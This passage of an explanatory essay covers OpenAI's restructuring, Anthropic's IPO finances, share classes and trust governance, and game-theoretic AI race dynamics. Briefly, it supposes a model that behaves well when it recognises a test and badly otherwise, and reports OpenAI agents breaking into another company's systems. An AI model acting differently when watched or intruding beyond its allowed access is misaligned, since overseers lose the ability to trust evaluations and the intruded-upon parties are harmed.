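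The attorneys general of Delaware and California challenged the plan in court papers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that they wanted to protect the public interest in the restructuring, not to stop it. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced the completion of the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and replace the corporation's directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent.

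The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which valued the whole company at $500 billion. In return for the stake, the Foundation gave up its claim to everything above the cap on investors' returns. If OpenAI becomes just a large and profitable business, the Foundation has probably gained, since investors might never have reached the cap. If OpenAI builds something that transforms the economy, the Foundation would have received far more under the old terms, although it also has a right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

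Taylor, who chairs the board, presents it as an advantage that the Foundation grows richer as the company succeeds. For anyone worried about the profit motive, this is a drawback, because the body that is supposed to put the mission first now has most of its wealth in shares of the company it supervises.

Musk had sued in February 2024, alleging that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, "stole a charity". He asked the court to undo the restructuring, remove both men and return more than $130 billion to the non-profit. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland found after about 90 minutes of deliberation that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Neither ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reported.

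The trial produced some evidence on whether OpenAI could have stayed a charity. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit company to compete with Google, and had registered one through his family office. If so, Musk, the most prominent critic of the change, had once agreed with the people he sued. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, and their side could point to the roughly $200 billion in value it had created for the non-profit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

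In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single funding round, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. That was nearly 900 times the cash donations it received in its non-profit years.

### Anthropic skips the non-profit stage

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 after losing faith in Altman's leadership (The Irish Times, *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing*, 2026). They made it a for-profit company from the start when they could have made it a charity, which suggests that they too thought donations could not pay for frontier models.

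Anthropic's need for capital has already led its chief executive, Amodei, to give up one principle. He had worried about taking money from authoritarian countries, but in a 2025 memo to staff he conceded that the company needed to raise funds in the Middle East. He wrote that a business can hardly run on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Euro2day's *Anthropic* (2025) reported the memo alongside a $13 billion funding round in which the Qatar Investment Authority took part. The decision was about investors, not model safety, so it does not show that Anthropic would release something dangerous for money.

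Investors' enthusiasm for Anthropic grew quickly. Protos calculated in *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) that they paid the equivalent of $5.61 a share in March 2025, $14.10 that September, $25.91 in February 2026 and $58.90 in May. The public paid $83 in November, almost 15 times the March 2025 price.

### What the prospectus discloses

Before an IPO, a company must publish a prospectus describing its finances, its risks and who controls it. Anthropic's prospectus reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year before, and a net loss of $104 billion. Most of that loss is an accounting charge, which Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts at $94.3 billion, or about 91 per cent of the total.

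The charge comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can later exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion with the right to take 100 million shares instead of repayment. At $10 each, those shares are worth $1 billion. If the price rises to $50, they are worth $5 billion, and the company records the extra $4 billion as a loss because it owes the lender something more valuable, even though it pays out no cash. Existing shareholders bear the cost because they will own a smaller part of the company after the exchange.

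Anthropic's operations came close to breaking even. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million for the third. Anthropic had also spent little of its investors' money. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes passages of the prospectus showing that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held about $132 billion.

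Most of Anthropic's spending is still to come. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months. A later version of the prospectus put the total at $900.9 billion, plus $150 billion to $175 billion under deals without a fixed price. About half is due by 2030, and payments continue until 2045. The commitments include $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft for cloud computing, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Some other commitments are easier to leave. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) notes that from 2027 Anthropic can end its contract with SpaceX on 90 days'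 notice.

These contracts are the most concrete commercial pressure in Anthropic's accounts. After the share sale the company had about $230 billion in cash, enough to cover the next year's commitments three times over. It could therefore afford to delay a new model by some months, particularly as its existing models would still bring in revenue. A long halt would be harder to fund, because the roughly $450 billion due by 2030 is about twice its cash. Anthropic would have to get the rest from customers, lenders or the resale of computing it had agreed to buy.

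The cash also helps explain Coxon's remark that it didn't matter whether people invested. If the IPO had failed, Anthropic would still have had most of the $132 billion. It could have kept training models for some time, though probably with fewer new contracts. In its prospectus, the company told investors to expect spending "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (2026).

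### How much the company is worth

Anthropic and its seven co-founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. The company sold 956.4 million of them, and the co-founders sold the other 23.6 million, for about $280 million each. Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately at the same price to seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, all of which supply it with chips or computing. Anthropic will spend some of that money on their chips and computing.

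The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price. AFP reported that Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion in the IPO and $1.3 trillion at the end of the day, but those figures use different share counts, so they don't show a loss in value. The first implies about 18.1 billion shares at the offer price and the second about 13.4 billion at the closing price.

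Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), a hostile commentary on the deal, breaks down the share count. About 13.2 billion shares existed after the sale. Employees held options to buy another 1.77 billion, at an average of $2.91 each. The company had also promised them 1.07 billion shares that had not yet vested and set aside 2.05 billion for future awards. The total, which analysts call the "fully diluted" count, is 18.09 billion.

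| Shares counted | Number | Value at $83 (offer) | Value at $111.50 (opening) | Value at $97.17 (close) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing shares | 13.20 billion | $1.10 trillion | $1.47 trillion | $1.28 trillion |
| Existing shares, options and unvested awards | 16.04 billion | $1.33 trillion | $1.79 trillion | $1.56 trillion |
| Fully diluted, including shares set aside for future awards | 18.09 billion | $1.50 trillion | $2.02 trillion | $1.76 trillion |

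These results agree closely with better sources. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives closing values of $1.27 trillion on existing shares and $1.75 trillion fully diluted. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives $2.01 trillion at the opening. The $1.3 trillion and $2 trillion figures therefore differ in both time of day and share count. Using the same share count throughout, Anthropic's value rose 17 per cent between the offer and the close.

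News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) values Anthropic at $1.4 trillion at the offer price. That implies about 16.9 billion shares, which matches neither of the usual counts. Subtracting the roughly 1.27 billion new shares that Anthropic sold to the public and to its suppliers from the fully diluted count leaves 16.8 billion, so the $1.4 trillion is probably the company's value before the share sale. The article compares this with a value of $2 trillion at the opening and reports a gain of $600 billion. Using the fully diluted count for both values gives a gain of about $515 billion.

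The middle row of the table is the fairest measure for most purposes. Employees will almost certainly use options that let them buy a $97 share for about $3, but nobody yet owns the shares set aside for future awards. By that measure, Anthropic was worth a little under $1.6 trillion at the close.

### Whether public money could have paid

Governments have financed projects this large before. The Manhattan Project, which Coxon used as a comparison in September, cost about $2 billion at the time. In today's money, that is somewhat more than $30 billion, and the Apollo programme cost roughly $300 billion. Anthropic's commitments for the next 12 months alone are about twice the cost of the Manhattan Project, but less than a tenth of annual US defence spending.

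Ordinary public research funding is far smaller than a leading AI company's spending. In 2023 a US federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing and data for academics, at $2.6 billion over six years. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened fully in 2025, cost about £225 million and has about 5,400 AI chips. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than three times the task force's proposed six-year budget, according to CNA's *Anthropic logged net loss of over $80 billion in first half* (2026).

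Academics could not have kept up by applying for grants, but a government that made frontier AI a national priority could have paid for it. This would have been easiest in 2019, when OpenAI was seeking billions over several years and the US National Science Foundation alone had an annual budget of about $8 billion. But OpenAI then had around 100 employees, no commercial products and an unproven idea that bigger models would keep improving. Legislators would have had to defend that bet to taxpayers, while private investors could accept a high risk of failure for a possible hundredfold return.

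Some states did later put public money into these companies, but as shareholders hoping for a return. The $13 billion that Anthropic raised in 2025 came partly from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and from GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves.

A publicly owned laboratory would not need to match Anthropic's entire current budget, because part of that budget pays for computing that serves customers rather than research. But it would lack the revenue from those customers, which had reached an annual rate of $81 billion by the end of October. It would also have to recruit from companies that pay in shares, which it could not offer.

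## Who controls Anthropic now that its shares are traded

Investors paid for Anthropic's growth without getting control of the company. Anyone can now buy a share on the Nasdaq and vote it, but public shareholders cannot win a vote that the founders oppose, even if they all vote together. The simplest version of Coxon's complaint about profit is that shareholders will make a company put their returns ahead of safety. Whether they can do that at Anthropic depends on who can vote on which decisions.

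### Five kinds of share

An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on the company's profits and a vote. Anthropic has separated the two. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock in the prospectus of 26 October, and Financial Express lists the same five from a revised version.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
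|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total on general matters |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
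| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few limited matters |

"General matters" covers nearly everything that shareholders decide, including their own proposals and the election of any director whom the trust does not choose.

A pension fund with 10 per cent of the Class A votes would have 4.99 per cent of the total vote on general matters, because Class A shares together carry 49.9 per cent. Even if every other Class A holder sided with the fund, they would lose to Founder LLC. The fund has no vote on the trust's directors. Selling more shares to the public would not change this, because the same 49.9 per cent would be split among more shares. In practice the founders would win by a larger margin, since they also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting some options.

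Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of them can direct the 50.1 per cent, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. If no majority of them can agree, the Class F share splits its votes in the same proportions as Class A. The pension fund's 10 per cent would then count as a full 10 per cent, and whichever side had most of the Class A votes would win. But a deadlock is unlikely on a yes-or-no question unless a founder abstains or has left.

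The founders' share is a late addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's column comparing the seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus, found no such share in the first. The trust held control at that stage. Anthropic has explained the change by describing the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

### Who chooses the directors and the chief executive

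The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The company wants them to have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust's lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that it is a "purpose trust", which means that the trustees must serve a stated aim rather than particular beneficiaries. That aim is the same as the company's, to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

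Anthropic picked the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. As of October, four of the five seats were filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Bernanke and Stubbs joined this year.

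Before the listing, four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board belonged to the trust. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei to two of the others, and outside investors had elected Yasmin Razavi to the third, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created the investors' seat in 2023, alongside the trust. Under the new rules, reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Class F and Class A holders vote together to fill all three of these seats. The founders have most of those votes, so investors lost the one seat they had been able to fill on their own.

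The trust's majority is less secure than it sounds. According to an Associated Press report, published as La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust elects three directors outright and nominates a fourth. It can appoint or remove the fourth only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the agency expects the founders to control. Other accounts give the trust four directors, which is consistent with this report if the fourth counts as a trust director but needs the committee's approval.

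| Position | Who chooses | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Three directors | The trust | The trust |
| One director | The trust, if the nominating committee consents | The trust, if the nominating committee consents |
| Three directors, including both Amodeis | Founder LLC, which can outvote all Class A holders | Founder LLC |
| Chief executive | The board | The board |
| Trustees | The other trustees, after consulting the company | The other trustees, by not renewing a term |

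Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on that nominating committee. Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder or group has most of the power to elect directors. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, KSL reported.

No trustee can dismiss Dario Amodei. An Anthropic spokesperson said so in 2023 in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit found no such power in the prospectus. The board can dismiss him, but with all seven seats filled that takes four votes. The three directors whom the founders elect, including the two Amodeis, would probably vote against it. The trust's three directors would therefore need the vote of the seventh director, whose appointment the founders can probably veto.

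In October the fourth seat was still empty after Jay Kreps's resignation in May, so the trust had the right to appoint most of the board but had not used it. The charter then in force let Amodei, as chief executive, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He could therefore have decided a three-to-three vote on a question such as whether to release a model. If that rule still applies after the listing, the trust gives up its majority whenever it leaves its seat empty.

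### Whether shareholders can still overrule the trust

In 2023, Morley and his colleagues wrote that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, and called this a "failsafe" for investors. The required supermajority would rise over time, but they did not give the figures. A critical essay, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, replied that nobody could judge the failsafe without them, since Amazon and Google might together own enough of the company to reach the threshold. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later reported voting thresholds found in a copy of the charter obtained from the State of Delaware, but argued that the earlier objections still held.

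The September 2026 charter is better for the trust. According to loops, it gives shareholders no way to override the trustees. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one requires a supermajority of several classes and the trust's consent. Under Delaware law, a class of shares also normally gets a separate vote on any charter amendment that would damage its rights.

However, the charter is only one of the documents that matter. The trust also operates under a trust agreement and is party to a voting agreement, and Anthropic had published neither when loops was writing in October. loops thinks the trust agreement probably still lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. The voting agreement could commit the trust to choosing directors in a particular way.

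The listing has changed who could use such a failsafe. Amazon and Google are now much less of a concern, because they hold mainly Class N shares, which have no general vote. If the trust agreement required 75 per cent of the general vote, public shareholders could not reach that alone, because they can hold at most 49.9 per cent. Founder LLC starts with 50.1 per cent and would need about half of the Class A votes as well. On those assumptions, the founders are best placed to weaken the trust, but they would need the support of investors, who might well favour the idea. The calculation would change if the threshold counted each class of shares separately or excluded Class F.

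### What Delaware law requires

The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh shareholders' returns, the company's public purpose, and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. Delaware's statute does not rank the three or set how much weight each should get.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press an example of the difference this can make. Twitter's directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong owner, but he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered who the buyer was.

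The law gives Anthropic's directors the same freedom when they decide about models, so the statute permits caution but does not require it. A court will treat directors as having done their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. A board that delays a model at great cost should pass that test easily, and so should a board that releases the same model after reading the safety report and deciding that the benefits outweigh the risks.

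Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and Delaware requires those suing to own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares between them. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need only the lesser of 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares. Going public therefore made such a lawsuit far easier to bring. At the first day's closing price, 2 per cent of Anthropic's existing shares would have cost about $26 billion, whereas $2 million bought roughly 20,600 shares, an amount that a campaign group with a few wealthy supporters could afford.

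People who own no shares cannot bring this kind of case, even if the directors must weigh their interests. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured by an AI system may still sue under other laws, such as negligence law, but that remedy comes after the harm and is no use against the kind of catastrophe Coxon fears.

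The trust has the same gap. Morley and his colleagues wrote that the company can enforce the trust's terms in court, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. They did not mention the public. Anthropic has included humanity in the purpose of both the company and the trust, but has left it to investors and insiders to enforce that purpose.

### A decision to delay a profitable model

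Anthropic could finish a new model next spring, with customers waiting for it and the finance team counting on the revenue. The safety team might then find that the model behaves well when it recognises a test and badly when it does not, and ask for six months to find out why.

Amodei and Anthropic's other executives and staff decide how to train and release Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Anthropic has told investors that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on which safeguards it must have as its models become more capable, could give Amodei a reason to wait.

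Outside shareholders cannot block the delay. They don't run the company, they can't replace a director against the founders' wishes, and a lawsuit would probably fail if the board had looked at the evidence. Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when that lowers the value of their shares. The board could overrule Amodei, but only if at least one of the trust's directors wanted a riskier course than he did.

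So investors don't have the votes to govern Anthropic's safety decisions. Unlike a conventional listed company, Anthropic does not have to worry about hedge funds buying a stake and campaigning for new directors. It has also forgone some revenue, for instance by limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic also cites its decision not to build image and video generators, but that is weaker evidence, since the decision also freed computing power for products that business customers wanted more.

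If Amodei wants to release the model and the safety team objects, the trustees cannot order him to stop. They can ask for information, though the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data. They can also appeal to the directors they elected. Two of these, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and the former White House official Chris Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee in October. If the directors they elected side with Amodei, the trustees can replace three of them with people who share the trustees' view, but that takes time and may still leave the trustees one vote short.

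It is unclear whether a decision to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model would reach the board. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, could not tell from the prospectus who has the final say. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told him he had seen no explicit rule that management must defer to the directors.

OpenAI is more definite on this point than Anthropic, whose trust has to act through other people's votes. OpenAI's chief executive or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. But under a memorandum with California's attorney general, a safety committee of the non-profit can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own standards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, does not sit on the commercial company's board. Most of the non-profit's other directors sit on both boards, so the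 committee might never use its power, but the attorney general negotiated that power and has it in writing.

Anthropic's arrangements therefore protect a cautious chief executive from investors much better than they protect the public from an incautious one. The founders would answer that they left OpenAI over how it was run and have little reason to repeat its mistakes. That may be true, but it relies on their character. Frazier made a similar point about the trustees, calling their selection "a gamble of sorts" on the people chosen.

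### How money still gets in

Money can affect Anthropic's decisions even without shareholder votes. Morley and his colleagues reported that Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. People who believe this will seek revenue for the sake of the mission, without shareholders telling them to, and will see a long delay as a threat to safety as well as to income. Founder LLC does not reduce this influence, because it gives the deciding vote to the people who hold the belief.

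Anthropic's staff probably put the strongest financial pressure on the company. At the first day's closing price, their options and unvested shares were worth about $270 billion. If the price halved, they would lose roughly half of that. They have almost no say in company votes, but they can leave, and Anthropic can't build or test a model without them. OpenAI's directors faced this pressure in 2023, when nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

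Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients at the time that the same thing could not happen there, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could. She has the better argument, because no class of shares can stop employees from resigning. The danger is smaller at Anthropic if the founders themselves delay a model for safety, because they would be asking employees, most of whom joined a safety-minded company, to accept a loss for a reason they understand. The danger would be much greater if the trust removed the founders.

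After an IPO, a "lock-up" normally stops insiders from selling shares for 180 days. The Legal 500 reports that Anthropic has staggered its lock-up. Directors, officers and some employees could sell a portion from the first day of trading, larger portions become available around the company's earnings announcements, and the founders may sell some of their shares after the first-quarter results. Hundreds or thousands of people will therefore have a personal reason to care about the share price on particular dates, which could influence whether an executive announces a delay in April or in June.

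Customers who own no shares can still punish Anthropic for a delay. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue, some $8 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Many customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, but Anthropic would still have to pay most of its cloud bills.

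Some of Anthropic's lenders are also its suppliers. Google agreed to buy $30 billion of its notes and the chip designer Broadcom agreed to buy $42 billion, and both also profit when Anthropic buys computing. The loans give them no general vote, but they still have influence because Anthropic will need them again for its next loan and its next data centre. A pause of several years would threaten the spending that their forecasts rely on.

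Oliver Habryka worried that a listing would add to the pressure on Anthropic to keep its lead. This seems right insofar as the share price affects employees, fundraising and recruitment, but wrong if it means that shareholders could demand a release. Before November the company's value changed only when it raised money or employees sold shares privately. Now employees can look it up at any time. A fall after a safety announcement would be public within minutes, and would make it more expensive to raise capital or attract recruits with new shares.

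Nobody has measured the size of that effect. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said in June that the public benefit status might lead some investors to value the shares less. The first day's rise suggests that buyers were not much deterred, but it does not show how they would react to an actual sacrifice, because Anthropic had not announced one that week. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

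### What the listing makes public

Now that its shares are listed, Anthropic must also publish its accounts every quarter, file an annual report on its business and risks, and promptly disclose certain major events. If it misleads investors about something important, including the safety of its models, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can take action and shareholders can sue. Gadinis thinks this openness could be as powerful a check as anything in the company's structure, because many people will ask questions and the company will want their trust.

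Some evidence already suggests that the rules can restrain a company's claims. In its first draft of the prospectus, Anthropic claimed "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history". The SEC's staff reviewed the draft, and the public version no longer included the phrase. The Legal 500's columnist infers from his own experience that the staff objected to it, although their letters were not yet public.

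But securities law exists to protect investors, who don't always need the same information as the public. Investors want to hear about a delay that would reduce revenue. They may have less use for the details of a failed safety test on an unreleased model, and disclosure rules would not normally require a company to publish them. Securities law can even restrict what a company says. When the Los Angeles Times asked Anthropic about its governance in October, the company declined to comment, citing the restrictions on what it could say during the IPO.

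### Giving away the money and keeping the vote

The seven co-founders have each pledged to give 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity to charity. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* traces their interest in philanthropy back to a car journey on which Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, then doctoral students, discussed which charities do the most good. The company has separately placed 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 per cent of the total, in its Public Benefit Fund.

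At the first day's close, each founder's holding was worth about $23 billion. A founder who keeps the pledge would still have more than $4.5 billion, and so would still have a reason to care about the share price. With or without a pledge, the next billion probably matters less to someone who already has billions than being right about AI does. But a founder who expects to save lives with the money has a generous reason to want a high share price, and may find it easier to excuse a risk taken for charity than one taken for personal luxury. The fund's stake, worth about $82 billion at the close, also gives its future beneficiaries an interest in a high share price.

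Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98 per cent of their shares and still have a say over the Class F vote. A founder loses that say by leaving the company, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". The Class F share begins to expire only when fewer than three of the seven founders remain. Lichtenberg says it then takes 90 days to expire, while the Los Angeles Times says about three years. A transition period mentioned by The Straits Times may explain the difference.

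Even after that, public shareholders would not gain control quickly. The trust's share has no expiry date, and the board would have three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms.

This arrangement is reassuring to people who mainly fear investors' influence, because seven founders who say they care about safety can resist market pressure for decades. It is much less reassuring to those who ask, as Coxon did in September, why a private company should be taking this gamble at all. The founders and a handful of trustees will choose the whole board, and no voter, regulator or court can replace them for misjudging the danger. The Los Angeles Times noted that it is unclear what would happen if the trustees and founders disagreed over safety.

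## How competition can push a cautious company to take risks

Anthropic's founders can outvote all its public shareholders, but they have no control over OpenAI, Google or any Chinese developer. If one of those rivals is about to pull ahead, the founders must either speed up or accept second place. Coxon described this pressure in September when he said Anthropic's people were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust nobody else to act responsibly. The technology blogger paddo argues in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that Coxon was restating the argument on which Anthropic was founded, and that he left because of it.

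The company's rivals can reason the same way. If each company thinks the others would handle superintelligence worse, they all hurry and spend less time on safety, which increases the danger for everyone.

Many people in the industry accept this account. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that by late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international way of slowing AI development. The signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one laboratory from slowing down alone. They know that pressure first-hand, but the belief is also convenient for them because it makes slowing down other people's responsibility, so the argument is worth checking.

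### A race between two companies

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the argument. Companies A and B are each trying to build superintelligence first. A values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe win by B at *v*, which is between 0 and 1.

Each company can either be careful or hurry. The chance of disaster is 10 per cent if both are careful, 20 per cent if only one hurries and 30 per cent if both do. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to win, but a company that hurries alone wins 90 per cent of the time.

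Suppose *v* is 0.5. If both companies are careful, they avoid disaster 90 per cent of the time, and A then has an even chance of getting 1 or 0.5, an average of 0.75. The prospect is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 to A. If A hurries alone, they avoid disaster only 80 per cent of the time, but A's average rises to 0.95, so the prospect is worth 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The other two results are calculated the same way.

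| Value to A when *v* = 0.5 | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 0.675 | 0.44 |
| A hurries | 0.76 | 0.525 |

A gains by hurrying whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both hurry, which triples the chance of disaster and leaves each with 0.525 instead of the 0.675 each would have had if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but would both do better if neither confessed.

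Whether A does better by hurrying depends on *v*. If B is careful, hurrying is worth 0.72 + 0.08*v* to A and being careful is worth 0.45 + 0.45*v*. These are equal when *v* is 0.27 ÷ 0.37, or about 0.73. The threshold is the same if B hurries, so whatever B does, A does better by hurrying when *v* is below the threshold and by being careful when it is above.

If a company cares only about money, *v* is close to zero, because a rival's success earns it nothing. For a charity that cares only about humanity, *v* depends on how much it trusts its rival. If the charity thinks a win by its rival would be as good as its own, except for an extra 20 per cent chance that the rival would later ruin everything, *v* is 0.8 and the charity stays careful. If it puts that extra chance at 50 per cent, *v* falls to 0.5 and it hurries.

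Coxon's remark to Axios about "excessive paranoia" of OpenAI and China is important to his argument because if people at Anthropic think their rivals are worse than those rivals really are, they could take risks that their own values do not justify. The mistake would also be hard for them to notice, because to them it would feel like acting responsibly.

Some distrust is reasonable, though. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, and a company can reasonably fear a victory by an authoritarian government much more than one by a competitor in the same city. Anthropic might put *v* at 0.8 for OpenAI and 0.2 for a Chinese state laboratory. In that case, better relations between the American companies would not remove the incentive to hurry as long as a Chinese developer was close enough to win.

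The incentive to hurry also weakens as haste becomes more dangerous. With *v* at 0.5, a company facing a careful rival no longer benefits from hurrying once doing so raises the chance of disaster to about 29 per cent. A company that believed the most pessimistic warnings would therefore have a selfish reason to slow down. People are most likely to fall into the trap if they think haste adds some danger, but not an overwhelming amount.

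### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, develops this argument more fully. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability and then chooses a level of safety from 0, at which its AI would certainly cause a disaster, to 1, at which it certainly would not. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The teams also have a degree of "enmity", which is how much worse a rival's safe win is for a team than its own. In the two-company example, enmity is 1 minus *v*.

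Suppose two teams are competing, enmity is 0.5, and both know that the leader is ahead by 0.2. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chooses 0.6, the second team can win by choosing just under 0.4, which is worth almost 0.4 to it. Losing would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it cuts its safety. If the leader chooses 0.4, winning and losing are each worth about 0.2 to the second team, so it has no reason to undercut the leader.

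The highest safety level the leader can hold is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, here 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. At that level, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent even if the better team wins. With a lead of 0.5, the leader could be completely safe, so a closer race is more dangerous in this model.

Armstrong and his colleagues found that extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. But extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. More surprisingly, they found that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is slightly behind can tell that a small cut in safety could win the race. Without that information, it would have to guess whether the cut would make any difference.

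Both results are unwelcome in 2026, when several companies are racing and each regularly publishes its models' test scores. But the result about information covers only what teams know about capability, so it gives no reason to hide how carefully a company works. In the two-company example, learning that a rival is more careful than expected would raise *v* and weaken the incentive to hurry.

In this highly simplified model, one team wins permanently, nobody can make an agreement, no government steps in, and only the winner's AI can do any harm. Real developers release a series of AI systems and can learn from small accidents before a large one happens. The mathematics shows that well-meaning people could end up in a reckless race, but finding out whether AI companies are in one requires looking at how they behave.

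### How Anthropic changed its pledge to pause

The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying at the time that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models outgrow the company's safety procedures. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

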